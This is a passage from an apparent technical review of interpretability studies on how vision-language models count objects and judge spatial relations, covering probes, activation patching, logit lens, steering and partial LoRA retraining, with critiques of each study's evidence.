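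The encoder evidently marks stones reliably, even at counts far beyond those it was trained on. The hidden number doesn't show that the model holds a total, though, because the probe gives 361 separate yes-or-no answers and the researchers add them up. A short program that checked each point of the original image for black pixels would get the same N_H. In *Counting Circuits*, Che, Xue and colleagues (2026) raise a similar objection to an earlier study, that a linear probe can count with over 99% accuracy on such simple synthetic images before the model has processed anything.

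The same limit applies to Pang and colleagues' probes inside the tiny language model. The probes scored 100% at every layer on boards with 50 to 99 stones, and the team concludes that the last layer encodes the exact number. If these probes work like the encoder probe, they show only that the marks are still present at the last layer.

A masking test gives better evidence that the model uses the marks. On boards that the model counted correctly, the team hid one to five stones by blocking attention to their tokens. If the model adds up marks, hiding k stones should lower its answer by exactly k. This happened almost every time for up to three stones, and in about three-quarters of cases for five. The model therefore does add up individual marks on boards of up to 49 stones. The test doesn't cover larger boards, where the model fails.

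### Comparing without naming

Pang and colleagues tested whether the model could add up more than 49 stones, the most it had seen on a board in training. They gave it a board and a string of letters and asked whether there were as many stones as letters. The model only had to answer "True" or "False", and half the correct answers were "True", so guessing scores 50%. The team reports accuracy above 70% with 50 to 99 stones, though it declined from the middle of that range. With 100 or more, accuracy fell to chance.

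In this task the model has to do the adding itself. Matching 75 stones to 75 letters requires some state that depends on the number of stones, and the model formed one for quantities beyond its visual training. The total may be rough, which would be enough if the unequal pairs were far apart, such as 60 stones and 90 letters. The model also needed training on comparisons, which may have taught it to form totals that it doesn't form when asked to count.

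The wrong answers to the ordinary counting question suggest that naming the total is at least part of the problem. On a board of 75 stones, the model's answers clustered on 49, on small numbers such as 5 and 6, and on empty replies. If the model had a rough total and could name it, its errors should cluster around 75.

The model may answer 5 or 6 because it writes numbers one digit at a time. No board in the image training had more than 49 stones, so a first digit of 5 or 6 was always the whole answer. For a board with 57 stones, the model may get the first digit right and then stop, as it learned to do in training. If this guess is right, the total was present, but the model had never learned to write it out after an image.

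Pang and colleagues propose a broader explanation, the *fractured magnitude hypothesis*, in which the model has separate representations of quantity for images and for text, with no general link between them. To test this, they removed attention heads one at a time to find the smallest set that each task needed. In 73.58% of 6,400 examples, the set for counting stones and the set for counting letters shared no heads.

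This figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many heads each task typically uses, because the tiny language model has only four. If each task needed one head, picked at random, the two tasks would use different heads 75% of the time. If each needed two, they would share no heads only about 17% of the time. Even if the heads are separate, the tasks could differ only in how they mark items (finding black stones or finding a letter) and add them up the same way.

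### The same probe in a large model

Pang and colleagues then tested Qwen3-VL-32B on smaller boards of 6 × 6 points with up to 20 black stones, each filling one merged visual token. The model's accuracy at counting stones dropped beyond five stones and approached zero by 15, while its accuracy at counting letters stayed above 50%.

The probe of Qwen3-VL detected stones with 99.37% accuracy at the encoder's output and more than 99% in the first 40 layers of the language model. Accuracy declined slightly over roughly the last 20 of the 63 layers probed. The average vision gap was below 0.1 stones, so the model's errors came almost entirely after the encoder. Pang and colleagues conclude that the model keeps the quantity through most of its layers and then fails to state it.

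The evidence for a naming failure in Qwen3-VL is indirect. The probe again reads one token at a time, so the flat curve over 40 layers shows that the marks last but doesn't show that the model has added them up. The team ran the comparison, masking and attention-head tests only on the tiny model. For Qwen3-VL, they rule out marking as the cause and attribute the failure to naming, but they haven't tested whether the model adds up the marks or holds a total.

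They also point to the pattern of errors. Qwen3-VL was often off by exactly one when it counted letters, but its answers were widely scattered when it counted stones. They interpret the scatter as a sign that the model was guessing because it couldn't connect what it saw to number words. But a noisy total would produce the same scatter, and the fault would then lie in the adding.

The prompt makes a naming failure even less likely. It told Qwen3-VL to write out a check first, such as the number of stones in each row. A row on this board has at most six stones, so if the model followed the instruction, it only had to name small numbers and add them in text. A wrong answer for 15 stones would more likely come from misreading a row, perhaps by losing track of which tokens belong to it. The coloured-grid experiments by Zhang and colleagues suggested a similar difficulty with tracking positions.

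### How marks could become a total

Even perfect marks don't guarantee a total. An attention head's weights add up to 1, so its output is an average and not a sum. Suppose that a head at the answer position reads 100 visual tokens, of which n show a dot. Dot tokens carry the value 1 and background tokens carry 0. Before scaling, the head gives each dot token a weight of a and each background token a weight of b. Its output is then

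r(n) = na / (na + (100 − n)b)

If the head ignores the background (b = 0), r is 1 whether there are 3 dots or 30, so a head that attends only to the objects can't distinguish one count from another. If it weights all tokens equally (a = b), r is n/100, and each extra dot raises it by the same amount. If it weights dots ten times as heavily, r is 0.09 for one dot and 0.17 for two, but 0.50 for nine and 0.53 for ten. Larger counts are then harder to tell apart than small ones, as they are in the models' answers. Real models combine many heads over many layers, so this is only an illustration of why the adding step could fail.

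A model could also count by keeping a running tally. Since visual tokens can attend to earlier ones, the token for the third spoon could record that it is the third, and the last spoon's token would then hold the total. In *Understanding Counting Mechanisms in Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, Hasani, Izadi and colleagues (2026) studied repeated items in text and images and built CountScope to read numerical content from internal states. They report that individual tokens or visual features encode an item's position in the count, and that this information can transfer to another context. They also report that representations of number emerge gradually, with small counts in the lower layers.

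Che and colleagues traced where the number goes afterwards with activation patching. They made 100 pairs of black-dot images with different counts, such as three and five, but otherwise the same layout. They then patched states from the five-dot image into Qwen2.5-VL-7B's run on the three-dot image and measured how often the answer changed from 3 to 5.

Before layer 15, pasting in all the image tokens usually changed the answer. From layer 15 onward, this effect fell sharply and the effect of the last prompt token rose, peaking at layer 23 of 28. The question tokens had almost no effect at any layer. Count information therefore seems to take a more direct route than left-right information, which Kang and colleagues traced through the words for the objects. This may be because the model doesn't have to pick out particular objects in a picture of only dots.

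The experiment shows that the answer position holds a number the model uses, but it doesn't show where the adding happens, because patching all the image tokens replaces both the individual marks and any running tally. Patching only the last dot's token, and then only the other dots' tokens, would help separate the two explanations.

Logit lens results suggest that naming the number is the last step. The correct number appeared among the ten highest-ranked tokens between layers 19 and 26, and ranked first only in layers 27 and 28. Che and colleagues also used a method they call HeadLens to translate the output of single attention heads into words. Some heads, mostly in layers 18 to 24, attend to the image and produce number words. Others, in later layers, barely attend to the image but produce numbers that closely match the final answer.

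Che and colleagues also found signs of an earlier fault. When they plotted the model's internal states in two dimensions, images with zero to four dots formed separate clusters, while those with more dots overlapped. If the states for different totals really do overlap, better naming can't recover the exact number. But such plots distort distances, and states that overlap in two dimensions may be easy to separate in the full space.

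### A total at the answer position

El-Shangiti, Nurgazy and colleagues (2026), in *The Count Is There, but Misaligned*, found that states for counts up to nine are often easy to separate. They tested two sizes each of InternVL2 and Qwen3-VL, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on four sets of 1,170 drawings and on CountBench, a set of real-world images. Each drawing showed one to nine shapes on a white background.

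At each layer, one probe learns to predict the true count from the answer position's vector, and another learns to predict the count the model then writes. If a drawing shows seven squares and the model answers 6, the training target is 7 for the true-count probe and 6 for the model-output probe. A third kind of probe predicts whether the answer is wrong.

Most probe designs scored above 80% on the drawings, and nearly perfectly for Qwen3-VL-8B, as measured by F1, which penalises both missed and false identifications. The exception was a probe that had to place all counts on a single scale, which did poorly in the later layers. Probes for the true count peaked in earlier layers than probes for the model's output, which peaked near the end. The answer position therefore contains information about the correct total before the final answer forms.

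This is stronger evidence than the Go-board probe gives that the model adds up the count and holds it. This probe reads a single vector, so the model did the combining. Like Chandhok and colleagues' probes, though, it may be tracking the coloured area, which grows with the count because all the shapes have a fixed size.

El-Shangiti and colleagues then asked whether the true count and the model's answer lie along the same directions in the state. They extracted the main directions that each probe reads, as the columns of two matrices U and V, and computed

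S = (1/k) Σᵢ σᵢ(UᵀV)

where k is the number of directions taken from each probe, and the σᵢ are the singular values of UᵀV, which measure how closely the two sets of directions line up. S is 1 if the probes read the same directions and 0 if all their directions are at right angles. With one direction each, S is the cosine of the angle between them, so directions 60 degrees apart score 0.5.

S was close to zero for the two nonlinear probe designs and higher for the linear ones. The team concludes that the models encode the correct count but read their answers from a different part of the state.

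A low score could also come from how the probes were trained. The researchers used about 936 drawings, while each state has roughly a thousand numbers or more, so many different sets of weights would fit the labels equally well. Even two probes trained separately on the same labels might find different directions. Qwen3-VL-8B answered 92% of questions correctly on one set, so its true-count and model-output probes there had nearly identical labels and should have matched closely. The near-zero average across models and sets is therefore hard to interpret without comparing two probes trained on the same target.

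### Pushing and re-prompting

To test whether the model responds to the directions that the probes found, El-Shangiti and colleagues pushed InternVL2-1B's state toward the correct answer:

x ← x + α · RMS(x) · d, with d = (w_y − w_ŷ) / ‖w_y − w_ŷ‖

Here x is the state at the answer position, w_y and w_ŷ are the probe's weights for the true count and for the model's original answer, RMS(x) is the typical size of a number in x, and α sets the strength of the push. If the state had 900 numbers, a push with α = 30 would be as long as the state itself. The team tried strengths from 5 to 65.

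Pushes toward the correct count raised accuracy from about 27% to a peak of about 46% on drawings with mixed colours and shapes, and by 6 to 8 points on two other sets. Pushes in random directions left accuracy unchanged at best and lowered it as they grew stronger. The later layers can therefore turn a stronger signal for the correct count into the correct word.

The researchers pushed the state toward the correct answer, which they took from the labels. The result shows what happens when the correct total is stronger in the state, but not that the model had already formed that total and failed to use it. A random direction is also a weak control because it doesn't point to any count. A stricter test would push the state toward a chosen wrong number and check whether the model writes that number.

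The team's practical method uses only the probe that predicts errors. When the probe predicts that an answer is likely wrong, the model gets the question again with its earlier answer and the message "That's definitely wrong. The correct count should be:". The table compares this method's accuracy, in percent, with that of re-prompting every question and of re-prompting the same number of randomly chosen questions.

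| Model | Images | First answer | All re-prompted | Random ones | Flagged ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2-4B | Mixed colours and shapes | 34.62 | 50.85 | 45.73 | 50.21 |
| InternVL2-1B | One colour, one shape | 23.65 | 30.48 | 28.77 | 35.11 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | One colour, mixed shapes | 66.95 | 77.49 | 71.94 | 77.49 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | CountBench | 79.92 | 89.02 | 81.11 | 88.59 |

The average gain was 5.3 points. The largest, 15.6 points, is in the top row, but re-prompting randomly chosen questions gained 11.1 points there. The error probe matters most for InternVL2-1B, because re-prompting every question lowered that model's accuracy or left it unchanged on three of the four sets of drawings.

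Re-prompting can also raise accuracy even if the model has no hidden count. A model that learns its answer is wrong and picks one of the other eight counts at random will be right 12.5% of the time. InternVL2-1B corrected between 8% and 17% of the errors that the probe flagged, so it may have been guessing again. Qwen3-VL-8B corrected 25% to 61%, and InternVL2-4B corrected about 26% on the drawings with mixed colours and shapes. Both rates are well above 12.5%, so these models evidently had some information about the count that their first answers didn't reflect.

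El-Shangiti and colleagues also trained error probes on the vision encoder's output and obtained high scores, but they warn against trusting those scores. Models make more errors on images with many objects, so a probe can predict errors by detecting a crowded scene, without information about the model's error on that particular image. The same shortcut could work at the answer position, although the team doesn't apply the warning there. Testing the error probe among images with the same true count would remove the shortcut.

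### Seen and expected counts

A model's prior knowledge may also supply a number that conflicts with the image. *Vision Language Models Are Biased* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tests how knowledge of familiar subjects affects counting. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (Zhou, Zhang and Wang, 2026) uses image pairs from that work, such as an ordinary ostrich and one edited to have three legs. Both images come with the same question, "How many legs does this animal have?" For the edited image, the correct answer is three, but knowledge of ostriches suggests two.

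Across 197 such pairs, Qwen2.5-VL-3B counted correctly in 138 of the normal images and only 6 of the edited ones. In 131 of the 138 cases it gave the same answer for both images. Asking it to "count the legs" made little difference.

Zhou and colleagues trained probes at the answer position in every layer to predict a number from 1 to 9. For edited images where the model had given the expected count, they checked whether a probe in any middle layer gave the visible count a probability above 50%, using only layers whose probes were more than 90% accurate on new images. This happened in 49.8% of cases for Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 62.5% for the 7-billion-parameter version. In later layers, the probes increasingly favoured the expected count.

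In these cases, the results suggest that the model had counted the extra leg but then answered with the number it expected. The other cases, half of the total for the smaller model, may have failed earlier, at marking or adding. The test is also somewhat generous, because it passes if any one of several layers meets the threshold.

The team then ran the 3-billion-parameter model on the normal image of a pair, replaced the answer position's state at one layer with the state from the edited image, and measured how far the score for the visible count rose relative to the score for the expected one. Swaps in the middle layers had almost no effect. The shift was 0.067 at the input to layer 27, 0.223 at that layer's output and 0.301 at the end of the model. Nearly all of the increase at layer 27 came from its attention step.

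Zhou and colleagues conclude that the model contains the visual evidence but doesn't use it until the late layers. The swaps allow another explanation for the delay. A swap at layer 15 changes only the answer position, so the visual tokens still come from the normal ostrich. When attention reads those tokens again at layer 27, it brings in information about the normal image's two legs. Although a probe can read the count from the state in the middle layers, that state may therefore matter less than the information that arrives later.

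The size of the final shift may be more informative. Swapping the state at the end replaces everything that the output layer reads, so 0.301 is the full average effect of the extra leg. Compared with the normal ostrich, the extra leg multiplied the odds of "3" over "2" by only about 1.35 (e^0.301). Most of the evidence had been lost or outweighed before the output layer, so the output layer alone can't explain these errors.

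### Repeated actions in video

The clearest evidence for a failure at the naming step comes from video. In *RepProbe*, Khoshnoodi and Bargal (2026) made clips that show an action repeated 1 to 20 times and asked models to count the repetitions. They then trained a linear probe on the answer position's state after the final layer, which is also the input to the models' linear output layer.

On real exercise videos, Qwen3-VL-8B's answers were off by an average of 7.88 repetitions, and the probe's by 3.05. On synthetic clips, such as a disc that flashes on and off, the model's answers were within one of the correct count 17.5% of the time, and the probe's were 92.5% of the time. All the synthetic clips last four seconds, so the probe couldn't have inferred the count from their length. The model's answers clustered on a few numbers whatever the true count, and 10 made up 13.7% of them. For Cosmos-Reason2-8B,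 the other model probed, a probe trained on shuffled labels did no better than guessing.

On the synthetic clips, the final state contained the total, but the output layer didn't turn it into the right number. On the real videos, even the probe was off by about three repetitions, so some of the error probably arose earlier, when the model marked or added up the actions. Older models may fail earlier too, since Chandhok and colleagues' probes on the language model's output did no better than the written answers for counts of one to four. If a model's main fault is in turning the total into a number, retraining only the output layer should fix most of its counting errors.

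## Which part must be trained to repair spatial answers?

Retraining only the output layer is one case of a more general test, in which researchers train one part of a model, freeze the rest and see whether the errors disappear. Unlike a probe, this test tries out a repair, but training one part can improve the answers even if another part caused the errors.

A toy model shows the problem. Let x be the mug's column minus the bowl's, so x is negative when the mug is on the left. The connector multiplies x by a number c, the language model multiplies the result by a number m, and the model answers "left" when

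s = m · c · x

is negative. Suppose that m = 1 but a faulty connector has c = −1, so every answer is wrong. Training the connector until c = 1 corrects the answers, but training the language model until m = −1 corrects them just as well. Researchers who trained only the language model would end up with a working model that still contains the faulty connector.

If the connector had c = 0, no value of m could help. A successful repair therefore shows that the frozen parts before the trained one passed on enough information, and that the frozen parts after it could use what it learned to send. A failed repair shows less, because if m = 0, training the connector would not help whether or not the connector was faulty. Training can also fail because it had too few examples or missed a solution that exists.

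### Red points and blue points

A model might also improve by learning to guess answers from the wording of the questions, for example because lamps usually hang above desks. Gazak, Swindle and Fletcher (2026), in *Sophon*, ruled this out by using pictures with no objects, only blue and red points on a grey background with grid lines. A program places 30 to 60 blue points at random, then makes the red set by shifting, rotating or rescaling a copy.

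The questions ask whether the red and blue points are aligned, which way the red points should move to match the blue ones, which of two pictures shows the better alignment, or how large the rotation or change of scale is. The points lie along a line, on a Cartesian grid with x and y axes, or on a polar grid, where a point's position is given by its distance from the centre and its angle.

Guessing scores about 50% on most of these questions. LLaVA-NeXT-7B got 47.7%, Qwen2.5-VL-7B 51.1% and LLaVA-OneVision-7B 52.1%. A fourth open model, Idefics3-8B, got 53.5% on a balanced set used for the training experiments. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 88.8% on BLINK Spatial, a benchmark of questions about photographs, yet it answered "counterclockwise" to all 200 questions about the direction of a rotation. A version with 32 billion parameters reached only 54.7%.

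Claude Opus 4.6 scored 77.2%, GPT-5.4 81.4% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 82.6%. Thirty untrained people scored between 84% and 94% on seven of the eight kinds of question that don't ask for a number, and 71% on the eighth, which asks for a direction on the polar grid.

### Readable at the encoder and at the answer

Gazak and colleagues trained linear probes on five vision encoders to predict the direction in which the red points should move. At each encoder's best layer, the probes averaged 83% to 85%, with 97% to 100% on shifts and changes of scale but only 57% to 78% on rotations.

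Another set of probes distinguished "left" from "right" at the answer position in the four open models, scoring 80% to 86% at every depth the team sampled, including the final layer. Removing the answer options from the prompt changed the scores by less than 3 points. In these tests, unlike Liao and colleagues', only the image varies with the correct answer, so the left-right information must come from the image.

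The models were close to chance on the same questions. Gazak and colleagues also report that when a model answers wrongly, the correct word is typically its second choice and always among its top ten. This is weak evidence that the model has worked out the answer, because the prompt names the options and any model that follows the instruction will rank them highly.

The team then replaced the picture with a list of the points' coordinates. On the line, LLaVA-NeXT's accuracy rose from 47% to 89% at judging alignment and from 41% to 85% at naming the direction. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 100% on both. On the Cartesian grid, the larger Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy at judging whether two sets were rotated relative to each other rose from 56% to 95.8%.

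The text version is an easier task, though, because the lists were sorted by their first coordinate and a shift along the line doesn't change the points' order. If the blue list starts with 0.12 and the red list with 0.27, the red points must move left, so the model can ignore the other numbers. The test shows that the language model can compare two written numbers, but not that it can make the same comparison between visual tokens.

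Gazak and colleagues call the problem a *readout-routing bottleneck*. On their account, the spatial signal reaches the answer position, but in a form that the last layers don't turn into the right word.

### One band of layers at a time

To locate the repair, the team trained different parts of the models with LoRA, which replaces a weight matrix W with

W′ = W + (α/r) · BA

and trains only the two thin matrices B and A. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a typical attention matrix has 3,584 × 3,584 numbers, or about 12.8 million. With the team's setting of r = 32, B and A together have about 229,000.

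They divided the language model into two bands. The *reader* is the last five layers, and the *workspace* is everything before it, which is 23 layers in a 28-layer model and 27 in a 32-layer one. They kept the output layer frozen. Each run used 1,000 training questions, and they tested the models on new pictures with equal numbers of each direction. The table gives accuracy in percent for three of the four models.

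| Part trained | LLaVA-OneVision | Idefics3 | Qwen2.5-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.6 | 53.5 | 56.5 |
| Connector only | 49.1 | 51.9 | 43.0 |
| Workspace only | 82.5 | 86.1 | 70.8 |

LLaVA-NeXT, whose encoder is a frozen CLIP, reached 84.2% after workspace training. This is further evidence against Chandhok and colleagues' argument that CLIP loses the distinction between left and right.

Training only the encoder left three models at 48% to 53% accuracy but raised Idefics3's accuracy by about 6 points. Probes on the last layer of the trained Idefics3 encoder scored about the same as before, and Gazak and colleagues conclude that the encoder had not learned to perceive anything new. It may still have learned to send the same information in a form that the frozen language model could use better.

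The study expresses the language-model results as a share of the gain from training all the language model's layers:

share = (A_part − A_base) / (A_language − A_base)

where A is accuracy. Training the reader alone recovered between −3% and 17% of the gain, and training the workspace alone recovered 96% to 102%. The second range doesn't fit Qwen2.5-VL, although the paper's introduction applies it to every model. Training all of Qwen's language layers gave 64.6%, less than the 70.8% from the workspace alone, so the share comes to 14.3/8.1, or about 177%. Training damaged this model's ability to tell up from down, and training the reader as well made the result worse.

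Retraining only the output layer, the repair proposed above for counts, recovered about 10% to 19% of the gain in Qwen2.5-VL.

The workspace is more than four-fifths of the language model, so these results rule out the last five layers more clearly than they locate the repair. The team's attention measurements narrow the location a little. In Qwen2.5-VL, the question's tokens attended most to the visual tokens in layers 13, 14 and 16, within a broader band from layer 7 to layer 18. Heavy attention shows where a model reads from the image, but not that training changed anything there.

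The connector's failure is also hard to compare with the workspace's success because training could change far more in the workspace. Idefics3's connector is a single matrix and LLaVA's is two, while the workspace has several matrices in each of 23 or 27 layers.

### The failed reader

The reader's failure is puzzling because a linear probe at the final layer can tell left from right in 80% to 86% of cases. A small change to the last five layers ought to be able to do the same.

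The small number of training examples may explain this. The full test suite has 25 combinations of picture type and question type, so if the 1,000 training questions were spread evenly, each combination had about 40, which is very few for finding one useful direction among thousands. The reader has to learn all the combinations, while a probe has to learn only one. The workspace might learn faster because one improvement, such as a better comparison of red and blue positions, helps with many kinds of question. Training the reader might therefore work with more examples.

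### Taking the updates back out

The team also trained the encoder and the language model together, then set parts of the update to zero and tested the models again. This shows which changes a jointly trained model depends on:

- Removing the update to the workspace returned all four models to 52% to 55%, a drop of 18 to 36 points.
- Removing the update to the reader changed accuracy by at most 1.4 points, and two of the models scored slightly higher without it.
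- Removing the whole update to the encoder changed accuracy by at most 1.3 points.

Updating the encoder was therefore unnecessary, even in models where it was not frozen during training. Probes on Qwen2.5-VL's encoder support this: their accuracy changed by less than 1 point after 1,000 training examples and by about 3 points after 10,000. But joint training changes whichever parts reduce errors fastest. If the language model can compensate for an awkward signal within a few hundred examples, training changes the encoder little, as in the toy model when m learns to be −1.

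### An answer that forms in untrained layers

The logit lens shows how a repair to the workspace reaches the answer. The team used it to compare the scores of the correct direction word and its opposite at each layer. In the untrained models, the correct word scored higher 48% to 51% of the time at every layer. After the team trained the workspace, the correct word scored higher 90% to 94% of the time at the final layer, by an average margin of 2.5 to 6.0. A margin of 2.5 makes the correct word about 12 times as probable as its opposite.

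This margin appears in the reader layers, which the team hadn't changed. Training the reader alone left the margin below 0.7 and the choice at chance. The reader in these models can evidently turn a suitable spatial signal from the earlier layers into the right word. A researcher who chose which layers to train only by where the answer emerges would have trained the wrong ones.

Gazak and colleagues also tested whether training turns the spatial signal toward the output layer's direction for "left" versus "right", which is the difference between the output weights for the two words. The angle between that direction and the one their probe reads was between 81 and 88 degrees in every model, trained or not, compared with about 90 degrees for random directions. They conclude that the repair works through the existing late layers instead of by aligning the signal with the words.

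The angle is weak evidence for this. At the final layer of a trained model, the output layer's direction must separate "left" from "right", or the answers would be wrong. But many other directions in a space of thousands of dimensions can separate them too, and a probe may learn one that the output layer doesn't use.

### Rotation, polar grids and new colours

Training on rotation questions alone left Qwen2.5-VL at 51% accuracy on the direction of rotation and lowered its accuracy on Cartesian shifts from 47% to 30.5%. Its average error in estimating angles fell from 22.3 to 10.5 degrees, but 44% of the trained model's answers were one of three numbers near the middle of the range, so the lower error seems to come from better guessing.

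Rotation is where the encoder is most likely to be part of the problem, since the encoder probes did much worse on it. The stronger models also fail here, with GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 scoring between 46% and 52% on the direction of rotation. People's estimates of the angle on the polar grid had a correlation of 0.69 with the true values, so the task isn't impossible for them.

The repair also depended on the grid. The table gives Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy in percent after training on 1,000 questions of each kind.

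| Test questions | Untrained | Trained on all grids | Cartesian only | Polar only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line | 45.0 | 79.5 | 66.2 | 72.8 |
| Cartesian | 55.4 | 88.0 | 93.0 | 77.6 |
| Polar | 50.8 | 62.0 | 51.7 | 67.3 |

Cartesian training didn't help the model with polar questions. On polar direction questions, accuracy fell from 51% to 26% because the model answered with Cartesian words such as "left" when the options were words such as "inward". Polar training helped with Cartesian questions. Cartesian training helped LLaVA-OneVision and LLaVA-NeXT slightly more on polar questions, with gains of 8.5 and 13.1 points.

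New marker colours lowered accuracy by 11 to 30 percentage points in the models with trained workspaces. With green and orange markers, LLaVA-OneVision's accuracy fell from 95% to 65%. Swapping the roles of red and blue lowered accuracy by 17 to 26 percentage points in three models and had almost no effect on LLaVA-NeXT. Changing the marker shape, background or image size mostly had little effect. The models had evidently learned to use the markers' positions, but had partly tied the direction words to the training colours.

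Training didn't make the models better at describing what they saw either. When asked to describe the picture before answering, Qwen2.5-VL named the correct direction in 63% of its descriptions before training and 57% afterwards.

Training also helped somewhat outside the point pictures. Qwen2.5-VL's score on BLINK Spatial rose from 88.8% to 93.2%, or about six more correct answers out of 143, but the gain shrank with 5,000 or 10,000 training examples. LLaVA-NeXT lost 7 points on BLINK but gained 6 to 9 points on What's Up.

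Training on photographs may carry over more widely. *GRAID* (2025) reports that LoRA training on spatial questions about driving scenes raised the accuracy of Llama 3.2 Vision 11B from 31% to 80.7%. It also reports results on a second collection of driving images, not used in training, and argues from them that the model learned spatial concepts that transfer. But two collections of street scenes are much more alike than Cartesian and polar grids are.

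Gazak and colleagues list several limits of their study. Most of the open models have 7 billion parameters. The transfer experiments used three training runs for Qwen and two for each LLaVA model, but only one for the larger training sets. They didn't test models with resamplers, the connectors most likely to lose positions, or models whose language layers attend to the image through separate cross-attention. They also didn't probe the connector's output, so an awkward signal could come from the connector even though training the workspace fixes the answers.

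### Several photographs of one scene

A second comparison comes from *Spatial Mental Modeling from Limited Views* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the MindCube benchmark. Each question comes with several photographs of one scene from different viewpoints, and typically asks about an object that isn't visible from one of them. For example, a model may have to use three photographs to work out what is to the left of a jar in the fourth.

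The team trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B on question-and-answer pairs with different parts frozen and tested it on 1,050 questions.

| Part trained | Accuracy (%) | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.81 | 397 |
| Encoder only | 37.81 | 397 |
| Language model only | 51.43 | 540 |
| Both | 52.67 | 553 |

Training the language model alone gave about 92% of the gain from training both it and the encoder. The rest of the gain was 13 answers, too few to show that training the encoder contributed anything.

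The identical scores in the first two rows are surprising, because training the encoder would normally change at least a few answers. The trained encoder may have barely differed from the original, or its update may never have loaded. Gazak and colleagues warn that vLLM, the program they used to run their models, silently ignores LoRA updates to the vision encoder unless researchers first merge them into the model's weights. There is no evidence that this happened in Wang and colleagues' experiment, but it would produce identical scores.

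Language-model training probably helped here for a different reason than in Sophon, where correct coordinates had nearly solved the questions on the line. When Wang and colleagues gave the untrained model a correct text map of the scene, with each object's place on a 10 × 10 grid, its accuracy fell from 37.81% to 32.00%. In MindCube, the model must also combine viewpoints and reason about turning around. It struggles with this even when it has the positions, so training the encoder couldn't fix the problem.

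The gain from training both parts was also uneven. Accuracy rose from 36.0% to 52.5% when each photograph showed a central object in front of a different neighbour, and from 45.2% to 67.6% when the camera moved around a short row of objects, but only from 34.0% to 34.5% when the camera turned on the spot.

### What changes inside the language model

In *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning*, Naghashyar, Batra and colleagues (2026) looked for where a language model changes when developers train it to use images. They compared Llama 3.1 8B with LLaVA-MORE, a vision-language model built from Llama 3.1 8B and a CLIP encoder.

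Their method uses a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that rewrites a model's state as a sum of a few directions chosen from a large set:

x ≈ b + Σᵢ fᵢ dᵢ

Each direction dᵢ is called a feature, fᵢ is how strongly it is active, and b is a fixed offset. In this study, at most 50 features were active at a time. The comparison has three steps:

1. Take sparse autoencoders that other researchers trained on the text-only language model.
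2. Continue training them on the vision-language model's states for 50,000 questions about images.
3. Measure the cosine between each feature's old and new directions. A low value means that the feature has turned to represent something different.

The team kept features that had turned a lot and also responded to visual input, about 5% of more than a million. Most were in the middle layers. From these, they picked features that were more active when questions contained words such as "left" or "behind", and that stayed active when the team replaced the question with a general request to describe the objects' positions.

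To test whether the model uses such a feature, they removed its direction v from the states at the text tokens:

y ← y − (yᵀv) v

They then measured accuracy on VSR captions that describe the relation the feature seemed to represent, and on general yes-or-no questions about images. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for four features.

| Layer | Relation | On that relation | On general questions | Random feature removed |
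|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | above | −15.54 | −0.10 | −0.88 |
| 9 | below | −11.19 | −0.80 | 1.08 |
| 12 | left of | −9.05 | −0.40 | −0.95 |
| 14 | at the right side of | −10.21 | −0.30 | −1.71 |

All 11 features with detailed results are in layers 7 to 23, inside Gazak and colleagues' workspace for a 32-layer model. Naghashyar and colleagues conclude that the model uses these features for spatial reasoning.

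The features might instead represent the words in the question. The team removed them only at the text tokens, and a model that can no longer process the word "above" properly will misjudge captions that use it, even if it locates both objects correctly. The general request meant to rule this out also asked about positions. Removing random features is also a weak comparison, because most features are inactive on any given question and removing an inactive one changes little.

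The team also estimated which attention heads drive the spatial features, using *attribution patching*. This approximates activation patching with a gradient, so the researchers don't have to rerun the model for every head:

effect ≈ (h_corrupted − h_clean) · ∇m

Here h is a head's internal vector, m is the strength of the feature, and ∇m is how m changes with h. The corrupted run replaces every visual token with an average vector. A few heads in the middle layers had most of the effect, and one in layer 13 was among them for several relations.

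These results agree with Sophon about depth but don't show which part needs training, because the study examined only the language model. It also compared only the text tokens. The autoencoders fitted the visual tokens poorly in the early layers, so the study could have missed changes in how the model first processes the image.

### Repairs that start at the encoder or connector

Several studies improved spatial answers by changing what reaches the language model. *The Spatial Blindspot of Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares three encoders, SigLIP, SigLIP2 and AIMv2, within the LLaVA design. It also adds a position code with separate row and column parts at the stage where the model aligns the image with text, and reports better results on several spatial benchmarks. Qi and colleagues also improved LLaVA's results by rescaling the visual tokens and adding features from the encoder's middle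 layers.

The strongest evidence that training a connector can help is still Pantazopoulos and colleagues' retrained resampler, which kept object positions far better than the frozen one. Sophon's finding that connector training doesn't help applies only to connectors that keep or merge neighbouring patches, so the two results don't conflict. A resampler that drops positions would leave the language model no position information to recover, like the toy connector with c = 0.

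Zhang and colleagues' comparison of original and finished encoders suggested that encoders can also improve when developers train them with the rest of the model. An encoder already trained this way may gain little from more training, which could be why Qwen2.5-VL's encoder barely changed in Sophon.

Other developers add a second encoder. *How Far are VLMs from Visual Spatial Intelligence?* (2025), a survey, argues that encoders trained to match images with text capture spatial information only coarsely. It credits three models that also take features from a network built to reconstruct 3D scenes, VLM-3R, VG-LLM and Spatial-MLLM, with much better spatial reasoning. The benefit doesn't extend to every spatial task. On MindCube, Spatial-MLLM answered 32.06% of the questions correctly, slightly below the 32.35% that random guessing scores.

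## Does training repair counting, and does the repair carry over?

Training only the last five layers or only the output layer fixed little on Sophon's pictures of red and blue points. Training only these late layers seemed more likely to fix counting, because probes on the final states of some models recovered totals that the models then misreported. Researchers have trained the output layer alone, the language model alone, and all three parts of the model together, and in each experiment they also tested whether the repair worked beyond the training images.

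### Retraining only the output layer

In *[De|Re]constructing VLMs' Reasoning in Counting*, Alghisi, Roccabruna and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on drawings of one to nine identical shapes against a black background. Each shape has its own cell in a 9 × 9 grid. The team built each drawing by adding one shape to a drawing with one fewer, and repeated every layout in 24 combinations of shape and colour. The questions listed the possible answers, so guessing scores 11%.

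Accuracy ranged from 20.5% for CLIP, which picked the answer that best matched the image, to 74.9% for PaliGemma 2. Accuracy also depended on details that shouldn't affect a count. The models were about 10 points worse on squares than on circles, and adding other shapes that the model had to ignore lowered accuracy in six of the seven models.

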